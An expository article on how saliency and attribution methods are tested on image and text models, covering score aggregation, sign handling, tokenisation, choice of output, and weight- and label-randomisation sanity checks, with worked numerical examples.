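# How saliency methods are tested on image models and on text models

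## What saliency methods do, and why they are hard to test

A saliency method, or attribution method, scores each part of a model's input by its importance to one output of the model. The scores for one input form a saliency map. Developers use these maps to find out what a neural network relies on, which is sometimes irrelevant to its task. For example, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues recall in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) that one image classifier recognised horses by a watermark.

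Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave an image classifier a photograph of a cat and a dog. The classifier computes a score for each of its classes, including "tiger cat" and "boxer". A saliency map for "tiger cat" is a picture of the same scene that is bright where the pixels mattered to that score, ideally on the cat. In a text example from *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021), a classifier classifies the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." as positive. Here the saliency map is a row of numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model takes as one unit of input). Most people would expect the highest numbers on "great" and "liked".

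### How the methods compute their scores

Many saliency methods start from the gradient. If f(x) is the model's score for a class and xᵢ is one number in the input, the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. A text model represents each token by a vector of numbers, its embedding, so the gradient has many entries per token, which the researcher must combine into one score.

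Input times gradient is the product xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this is exactly the amount that xᵢ adds to the output, whereas the gradient alone gives only the output's sensitivity to xᵢ. Multiplying by the input also means that any pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball never shows up on the map, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

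Both methods fail where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline input x′ that is meant to carry no information, such as a black image or a row of zero embeddings, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

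IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).

SmoothGrad is meant to reduce noise in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a single pixel can vary widely even when the image changes too little for a person to notice and the classification stays correct. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages the n gradient maps, (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise). On their image classifier, the maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and changed little beyond about 50 samples. For text, SmoothGrad adds the noise to the embeddings.

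Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, produces maps that distinguish between classes but lack fine detail. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which contains coarse feature maps Aᵏ, each responding to some kind of visual content. Averaging the gradient of the class score over each feature map gives that map's weight αₖ, and the saliency map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the saliency map is only 14 by 14 cells. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marks the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation, an older gradient-based method, produces much sharper maps, but they are nearly the same for both classes.

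*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Altered copies of a text lack some of its words, while altered copies of an image have some superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't explain some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of particular superpixels won't explain why.

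A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, recomputes each token's vector in every layer as a weighted mix of the vectors of all tokens. These attention weights are available without extra computation, but Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) argue in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that reading them as importance ignores most of what the network computes. Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights together across layers, also produces the same map whichever class one wants to explain, so for an image of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" would be identical. A transformer also has many sets of attention weights, and there is no single way to turn them into one score per token, so Madsen and colleagues took their attention scores from an older recurrent network.

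Relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, so that the shares, called relevance, add up to the same total in every layer. In a linear layer, if unit i contributes zᵢwᵢⱼ to the total zⱼ of unit j, it receives the same fraction of unit j's relevance: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ)Rⱼ. Transformers need further rules because attention multiplies the attention weights by the vectors they mix, and both depend on the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two such rules. One treats the attention weights as constants, which sends all the relevance to the vectors, while the newer AttnLRP splits it equally between the weights and the vectors. Chefer and colleagues combine relevance with the gradient of each attention map and keep only the positive part, which produces a separate map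 for each class.

### The missing answer key

Saliency scores are hard to test because nobody has the correct scores to compare them with. Smilkov and colleagues said so in 2017 and judged their maps by eye. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot supply the correct explanations to test against, because anyone who understood the model well enough to mark its true reasons would not need an explanation. Human labels also carry assumptions about what the model *should* have done, and an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. Early vision studies compared saliency maps with boxes drawn around the main object, but a box records where the object is, which may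 differ from what the classifier used. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients gave part of the credit to the leaf, and Sundararajan and colleagues think this may well be right, since context can be evidence. Language models have no ready equivalent of these boxes, as Ding and Koehn (2021) observe in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*.

Experiments on the model have a different problem. If blanking out the top-scored pixels hardly changes the class score, the saliency method may have chosen the wrong pixels, the model may behave strangely, or the blanked image may be so unlike the training data that the output means little. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate these explanations. They turned instead to axioms, mathematical properties that any good method ought to have, such as the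 rule that scores sum to the change in output. Axioms rule out some methods, but they do not determine which map is right.

An example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows why saliency methods are hard to test. Let the model be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. Both results obey the sum rule, and they differ because they compare the input with different baselines. There is no unique answer even though the model is a single multiplication that anyone can inspect. This seems a deeper obstacle than the complexity of neural networks, since understanding the model better would not remove it.

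The film review raises a similar difficulty. "Great" and "liked" are redundant because either word reveals the sentiment. If the classifier's output stays high as long as one of them remains, a method that deletes one word at a time will score both at zero, even though deleting both would change the classification.

With so much room for choice, methods often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Bastings and colleagues show one sentence in which the token "eastwood" receives the highest score from a gradient method, a middling score from integrated gradients, and the lowest from both LIME and input times gradient. A developer checking whether the classifier ties that name to a label could find evidence for or against it, depending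 on the method.

### Looking right and being right

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

A saliency map can match how a person would read a text and still be wrong about what the model used. Bastings and colleagues report, from earlier studies, that sentiment classifiers built on BERT, a widely used transformer language model, learn to largely ignore the text of a film review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Suppose that such a classifier receives "The movie is great. I really liked it. 9 / 10", and that a saliency method highlights "great" and "liked", as a human reader would. The map is wrong because the rating decided the output.

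An explanation can also look wrong when it is accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. Among the top words for one message was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. But the word occurs in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belong to "Atheism", so the classifier could use it to tell the two classes apart. An evaluation that rewarded sensible-looking words would have given LIME a lower score for this useful finding.

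A saliency map can help the people who use it without being faithful to the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that look better and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps had anything to do with the model's reasons.

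### Pixels and tokens

One test of saliency methods alters parts of the input in order of importance. Arras and colleagues recount that researchers devised it for pixels and later extended it to words. Pixels and words differ physically, so a procedure that is simple on one can be awkward on the other.

Pixel values are continuous, so a researcher can darken a pixel slightly, add noise too faint to see, or fade the whole picture to black, and every intermediate step is still an image. Text is made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has no token halfway between "great" and "good". Methods that need small steps change the token embeddings instead. Integrated gradients, for example, passes through vectors that don't correspond to any word. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of robustness to small input changes are hard to apply to language because text is discrete, and Chefer and colleagues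 find it unclear how perturbation methods should treat discrete tokens.

Images also have far more pixels than texts have tokens. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. In the datasets that Madsen and colleagues used, sentences from film reviews average 20 tokens and full reviews 181, although some hospital records exceed 2,200. Removing the top tenth of the input therefore removes 1,000 pixels from the image but two tokens from an average review sentence. The gap is smaller for vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares of pixels, called patches, and use them as tokens. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) uses 196 patches per image, about as many as there are tokens in an average full film review.

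Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a missing pixel can usually be predicted from those around it, and a picture with many scattered gaps can still be recognizable. This is a good reason to treat superpixels or patches, rather than single pixels, as the unit. The words around a missing word limit what it could be but don't determine it. For example, both "great" and "dull" fit after "The movie is".

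Word order affects the meaning of a text, and one word can reverse the meaning of the others. Adding "not" turns "The movie is great" into a complaint, while changing a single pixel seldom has such an effect on a photograph. The effect of "not" depends on the presence of "great", and a list of separate scores for each word can't record that dependence. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the independence of each part's contribution as one of the assumptions behind heat maps, without endorsing it. Ratings also depend on how words combine. "3 out of 10" indicates a bad review, but "3" alone does not, and neither do the same four tokens in another order.

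Some models take an image and text together, so a single experiment has to handle both kinds of input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs the selected image regions and replaces the selected words of the question with a padding token, a filler symbol.

Researchers have no known correct map to compare a saliency map against, so they test for consequences that should follow if the map is faithful. Some tests change the model or slightly alter the input, then check whether the map changes when it should and stays the same when it should. Deletion tests remove the parts with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. Retraining tests train a new model on data without those parts and use its accuracy to judge how much useful information was left. Other researchers plant an artificial cue in the training data, so that they know what the model relies on, and check whether the map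 ranks it first. The remaining tests involve people, who mark the parts they consider important or try to use the maps.

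## From raw scores to one value per pixel or per word

A saliency map has one score per pixel or token, but a gradient has several entries for each. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so the gradient has three entries per pixel. For the standard version of BERT, it has 768 entries per token. There are several ways to reduce these entries to a single score, and they can produce opposite rankings from the same gradient.

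### Combining colour channels and pixels

Two common ways to reduce an image pixel's three channel scores to one value are to take the largest absolute value or to add the scores. Suppose one pixel has the scores (0.6, −0.5, −0.1) and another has (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The first pixel ranks higher by largest absolute value (0.6 against 0.2), but the second ranks higher by sum (0.6 against 0) because the first pixel's positive and negative scores cancel out.

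For some methods, the sum has a precise meaning. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) scores every combination of position and channel in satellite images, which can have many more than three channels. The sum of these scores over channels at one position equals the change in the output when baseline values replace all the channels at that position. Summing over positions instead ranks the channels, which shows which wavelengths mattered.

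Many tests then pool pixels into larger units. One deletion test in *Playing the network backward* (2026) adds up the scores in each square of 39 by 39 pixels and removes whole squares, starting with the highest total. Superpixels differ in size, so adding and averaging can rank them differently. A superpixel of 1,000 pixels that score 0.01 each has a higher total than one of 100 pixels that score 0.05 each (10 against 5), but a lower average. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the scores in each segment and then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative scores within a segment cancel. If it took absolute values first, a segment with strong scores of both signs would rank near the top.

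### Combining embedding dimensions

Bastings and colleagues list four reductions that researchers use for text. Let e be a token's embedding and g the gradient of the output with respect to it, each with D entries:

- L1 norm: |g₁| + … + |g_D|
- L2 norm: √(g₁² + … + g_D²)
- mean: (g₁ + … + g_D) / D
- dot product: e₁g₁ + … + e_Dg_D

The dot product is input times gradient, summed over the embedding dimensions. The mean and the dot product keep the sign, while the two norms discard it.

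Take the text "I liked it" and a model with only two embedding dimensions, with invented numbers:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| liked | (4, 3) | (3, −4) | 7 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| it | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The L2 norm ranks the tokens, from highest to lowest, "liked", "I", "it". The dot product reverses this order, and the mean ranks them "I", "it", "liked". The dot product for "liked" is zero, even though its gradient has the largest L2 norm, because the first dimension adds 4 × 3 = 12 and the second adds 3 × (−4) = −12.

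Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the L2 norm measures the most that a small change of fixed size in a token's embedding can move the output. If the embedding of "liked" moves by 0.01 in the most effective direction, the output changes by about 0.05. The dot product measures how the output changes when every entry of the embedding grows or shrinks by the same percentage. Shrinking both entries of "liked" by 1 per cent leaves the output roughly unchanged, because the two effects offset each other.

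A total of zero is still ambiguous, because a token the model doesn't respond to also gets zero. *READ* (2026), a method for video models, has the same problem when it adds up the contributions of a network's successive blocks. To address it, *READ* divides the absolute value of the signed sum by the sum of the absolute values. In the example, this ratio is |12 − 12| / (12 + 12) = 0 for "liked" and 1 for the other two tokens. *READ* uses the ratio to lower conflicting scores further, whereas showing whether the model responds to "liked" would require raising them.

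In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) summed integrated gradients over BERT's embedding dimensions because a single dimension means nothing to a human reader. Positive and negative values can cancel in the sum, and they think this is one reason why text maps and image maps react differently when a researcher randomises the model's weights. Values can cancel in the mean too. When Bastings and colleagues tested BERT with planted cues, both norms ranked those cues at the top far more often than the mean did, although other researchers had rejected the L2 norm because it has no sign.

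### Keeping or discarding the sign

The sign of a score means different things in different methods. In a plain gradient map, a negative score means brightening the pixel would lower the class score. Brightening a black ball on a white background may make it harder for a classifier to recognise, so the ball's pixels can have negative gradients even though they are the evidence for the class. With integrated gradients, a negative score means the pixel lowers the class score relative to the baseline.

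This may help reconcile two results. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) measured how well saliency methods find a pattern planted in images. All three of its gradient-based methods did better with absolute values, on each of three datasets. But Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, found that absolute values made the better methods worse, including a version of integrated gradients. Their test divides an image into 16 patches, adds up the scores in each, and removes one patch at a time. A map does well if removing patches with higher totals causes larger drops in the logit, which is the class score before conversion to a probability.

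The kind of method can't be the whole explanation, because Hesse and colleagues also got the opposite result on their own models with a different test. In the usual deletion test, where they removed more and more of the image in the order given by one fixed map, absolute values did better. When they recomputed the map after every removal, the signed versions of input times gradient and integrated gradients did best. They suggest that magnitude matters more when the test removes much of the image, and sign matters more when it removes little.

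Some benchmarks process the scores from every method in the same way. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes the absolute value of every score and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before any test. This makes methods with different scales comparable, but it discards the sign, so a pixel that counts heavily against the class ranks beside one that counts heavily for it. For text, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) divides each score by the sum of the absolute scores in the map, which also makes the scales comparable but keeps the sign.

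The choice can even vary within one results table, so that a method's deletion and infidelity scores describe different reductions of the same map. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the largest absolute channel value for deletion tests and all the signed channel scores for infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the output change that a map predicts for random perturbations and the change that occurs. It requires signed scores because the map must predict whether the output rises or falls.

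### Word pieces, special tokens and different tokenisers

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may divide an uncommon word into several pieces. *DePass* (2025) reports that scores can spread over these pieces, and recommends adding them up to get a score per word. Its scores sum exactly to the output logit, and adding the pieces preserves that total, while averaging would not. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes a gradient method that also adds, summing the L1 norms of all the tokens in a source. But norms are never negative, so extra tokens can't lower the total, and a long source can outscore a short one by length alone.

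Two models may split the same sentence into different tokens, which makes their maps hard to compare. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 239 language models by spreading each token's score evenly over its characters, then adding up the characters in each word. If one model scores "disliked" as a single token at 0.8, and another scores "dis" at 0.6 and "liked" at 0.2, both give the word 0.8. Many tokenisers attach the space before a word to that word's token, but *ABLE* credits the space to the previous word. In "I liked", if the token for "liked" includes the space, it has six characters, and a sixth of its score goes to "I".

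The size of the unit also affects how similar two models appear. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed parts of the prompts in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and compared the effects across models. Agreement between models was 0.451 when the unit was a sentence and 0.168 when it was a word. *The Query Channel* (2026) compares tokens to superpixels and argues that dividing text very finely may prevent masking methods from recovering faithful scores.

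Language models also receive tokens the user never typed. BERT has a start token and a separator token, and chat models wrap each message in a template of markers. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 short factual questions. The template tokens received 36 per cent of the total absolute score, much of it on the start token, which absorbs attention without carrying content. The question received 25 per cent, the standing instructions 10 per cent, and the words the model had already generated 29 per cent. Dropping the template tokens afterwards raises the question's share to 39 per cent but does not change how the remaining tokens rank by score.

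Bastings and colleagues kept the start and end tokens in every altered copy when they ran LIME, so LIME could not give those tokens any importance. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves out punctuation and formatting tokens to reduce noise. Leaving them out makes the maps easier to read but would hide a model's reliance on a question mark.

### Which output the scores explain

A saliency map explains a single number, and a classifier produces at least two for each class, the logit f_c and the probability p_c = exp(f_c) / Σₖ exp(fₖ). The probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so removing the dog from a photograph of a cat and a dog can raise the probability of "tiger cat" even if its logit stays the same.

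Hesse and colleagues found that almost every method did worse in their patch test when it explained the probability instead of the logit. But their test measures drops in the logit, which favors maps that explain the logit. Martino and Tschiatschek's method explains a logit, but their deletion test measures a probability.

Whether the choice changes the ranking depends on the method. With two classes and a single logit f, the probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), and its gradient is

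∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token, so a plain gradient ranks the tokens identically for the logit and the probability. With integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path from the baseline to the input, so the ranking can change. This fits the results of Bastings and colleagues on two-class models, where only integrated gradients differed noticeably between logits and probabilities.

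The choice of which output score to explain matters more for a generative language model, which picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. Nguyen explained the same generated token by its logit, its log-probability and its probability, and compared how each ranked the prompt tokens. The rank correlations were 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Between 43 and 60 per cent of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same.

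Numerical error may account for some of Nguyen's reordering. His model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input. In a check on 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores differed from its correct value by a median of 47 to 121 per cent, depending on the number of steps. Still, his rankings were more than noise, since they beat random ones on 91 per cent of the generated tokens in a deletion test.

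For text generation, one must also choose which tokens can receive a score. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", its input includes the French words already written, and integrated gradients gives them most of the credit because they help to predict the next word. If one holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit goes to "black". In the experiment with 120 questions, this change also reordered the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two versions. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could therefore conclude that the source document played no part, only because the summary's earlier words were also scored.

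To explain a whole continuation, researchers usually add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* explains this sum for generated text, and Wang and colleagues explain it for each option of a multiple-choice question. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the log ratio of the response's probability with the token to its probability without it. Effects can cancel here too, so a token that makes one word of the response more likely and another less likely by the same factor gets a score of zero.

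*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares saliency scores with brain recordings of people listening to a story. The scores explain the model's prediction of the next word in the story, or of only the first piece of that word if the tokeniser splits it.

Liu and colleagues argue that a single predicted token is often the wrong thing to explain. When a model translates a difficult line of Dante, many phrasings are plausible, so a saliency map for one of them explains an arbitrary choice. They also compute scores for the direction in which the whole distribution over next tokens changes most, and for the model's confidence. In tests that removed tokens, these two versions significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

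Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so researchers have to compare the generated texts instead. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) evaluates its method, ESCI, with three measures of how well an altered prompt preserves the original answer. On Llama 3.1, ESCI beat simple string matching when measured by logical entailment. The gap between keeping the top sentences and removing them was 0.108 for ESCI and 0.060 for string matching. String matching did better on log-likelihood because it selects sentences that share the answer's exact wording.

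## Randomising the model and nudging the input

A saliency map that reflects what a model relies on should change when a researcher randomises the model's weights, and should hardly change when the researcher alters the input in a way that makes no difference to the model. A map can pass either test alone and still be useless as an explanation. Random scores pass the first because they differ from one model to the next, and a map that gives every pixel the same score passes the second because it never changes.

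An edge detector is a classical program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model, so its output stays exactly the same when the classifier's weights are randomised. This failure is easier to miss because the output barely reacts to faint noise and can look like a good saliency map, since edges often belong to the object that the classifier recognises.

### Randomising weights and labels in image models

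In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gradually replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. They randomised the top layer, which produces the class scores, then the next layer down as well, and so on until nothing the network had learned was left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large convolutional network. After each step, they computed a new saliency map for the same image and compared it with the original. In a variant, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the others intact.

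Adebayo and colleagues used three measures of similarity to compare saliency maps. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. They computed it from both signed scores and absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures window by window, and a measure called HOG compares the directions of edges.

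Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as more layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape stayed visible after many steps, and the rank correlation between absolute values stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

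Multiplying by the input explains this mixture. Randomising the weights turns the gradient into noise with arbitrary signs, but the pixel values stay the same, so pixels with large values tend to keep large scores. In a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise and the integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

Edges can also appear without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform region, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and so does the gradient, which therefore outlines the objects even when the filter is random.

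Their other test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. They shuffled the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and of a similar set of clothing images, and trained new networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled data. Such a network can only memorise its training data, so it does no better than chance on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and input times gradient, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see, so an analyst could mistake such a map for a sound explanation.

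### The same test on text

Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the cascade on images and on text, mainly with integrated gradients. They computed a "global" version, which is the usual formula, and a "local" version, which leaves out the multiplier (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and keeps only the average gradient. The image model was Inception, and the text model was BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. At each step they drew ten sets of random weights.

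On images, the local maps looked like noise from the third randomised layer onwards, while the global maps still showed the picture. The SSIM between the original map and the map after randomisation was almost twice as high for the global version.

On text, neither version kept its resemblance to the original. Here the measure was cosine similarity, which for two maps a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

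The similarity score is 1 for maps that agree up to a scaling factor, −1 for maps with all signs reversed, and 0 for unrelated maps. After randomisation, the median score was close to zero for both versions.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that saliency maps change more under randomisation on text than on images, and that findings about images do not carry over directly to text. They explain the difference through the multiplier, which does not depend on the weights. For an image, the multiplier is the picture minus the baseline, so a global map contains a copy of the picture whatever the model has learned. Embeddings have no such visible structure, and the multiplier's effect largely cancels out in the sum over a token's embedding dimensions.

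The label test, which trains a model on shuffled labels, gave similar results. On MNIST, the global maps still showed the digit, while the local maps looked random. On text, the words highlighted for BERT changed noticeably.

### How much of the contrast comes from the text

The comparison changed several things at once. The image model was a convolutional network and the text model a transformer. The main figures show one image and one sentence, and the supporting averages cover only ten of each. The most serious difference is the similarity measure, which was SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text.

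An appendix by Kokhlikyan and colleagues applies Spearman rank correlation to both images and text. On images, the correlation fell close to zero once they had randomised the last layer and stayed there, for both the global and the local version. On text, the median correlation was also close to zero, so by this measure there is no contrast between images and text to explain.

The formula for SSIM suggests why it gave a different answer. For one window in maps A and B,

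SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean score in the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Where the image is close to the baseline, the multiplier is close to zero, and both global maps are nearly blank. Only the constants then remain, and both fractions are close to 1. A dark corner of the photograph counts as a near-perfect match even though the model is destroyed. In cosine similarity, scores near zero add almost nothing to the sum. This probably accounts for part of the high SSIM of the global maps.

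The sign of the scores matters as well. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used unsigned scores in a similar test on text, taking the L2 norm over embedding dimensions for the gradient-based methods. They paired four datasets, including SST-2, with four BERT-type models. For each of the 16 pairs, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the pretrained encoder. They made a third by randomising those layers in a trained classifier.

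They then took the top quarter of the tokens from each map and divided the number of tokens that two maps shared by the number that appeared in either. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the overlaps in per cent were:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

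KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model to the outputs for inputs with some tokens missing. Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would overlap by about 14 per cent, since on average they share a sixteenth of the tokens and together cover seven sixteenths. For the three gradient-based methods, the overlap between a trained model and the randomised model was far above 14 per cent and close to the overlap between two trained models.

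For BERT on SST-2, the combination that Kokhlikyan and colleagues studied, integrated gradients gave an overlap of 49 per cent after randomisation, which means that about two thirds of the top tokens stayed the same. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, however, found that the maps lost their resemblance. The signs of the scores could explain the difference. A random top layer may turn "fantastic" from evidence for a class into evidence against it in some draws and leave its role unchanged in others. The cosine similarity between signed maps would then be positive in some draws and negative in others, with a median near zero, even if "fantastic" had the largest absolute score every time.

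Results for image maps also depend on whether the scores are signed. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, randomised the final layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was 0.18 with signed scores and 0.61 with absolute values. On both images and text, then, the map seems to change a great deal when compared using signed scores, but much of it seems to survive when compared using unsigned scores. Most of the reported contrast between images and text therefore seems to come from the measures. Global image maps do differ from text maps in containing a copy of the picture, but the size of that difference is unknown until a vision transformer and a text transformer are tested with the same measure.

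Short texts also make each comparison unreliable. Kokhlikyan and colleagues' example sentence, "It is such a fantastic movie", has seven tokens including the start token. The cosine similarity between two unrelated signed maps typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, where n is the number of scores. That is 0.38 for seven tokens and 0.01 for 10,000 independent pixel scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues did find a wider spread of correlations on text.

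The results also depend on whether the map scores tokens or sentences. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests with a score for each sentence instead of each token. Sentence maps agreed more between two trained models and less between a trained and a randomised one, which is the desired pattern. In almost half of the film reviews tested with BERT, the trained and the randomised model had no top sentence in common. Part of that result is due to chance. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two pairs picked at random have no sentence in common 54 per cent of the time. But chance can't explain the higher agreement between trained models.

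*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) later repeated the test on text and separated trained from randomised models more clearly. It compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained to give more robust explanations. For the ordinary classifiers, overlaps were 0.33 to 0.44 between trained models and 0.16 to 0.27 between a trained and a randomised one. With training for robust explanations, the ranges were 0.41 to 0.56 and 0.12 to 0.28, respectively.

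### Objections to randomisation tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail the model randomisation test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit and a random network can respond to little else. Similar maps may therefore be correct for both networks. ImageNet, the usual set of photographs for training classifiers, has a milder form of the problem because most of its images show one centred object.

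To remove this overlap, they built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one responds to. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In a second task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now marked the relevant object for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The plain gradient did the same.

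Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, even when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods passed. Their evidence is a set of example maps that the reader judges by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Still, if a method's maps follow the relevant object from one network to another, the method must depend on the weights.

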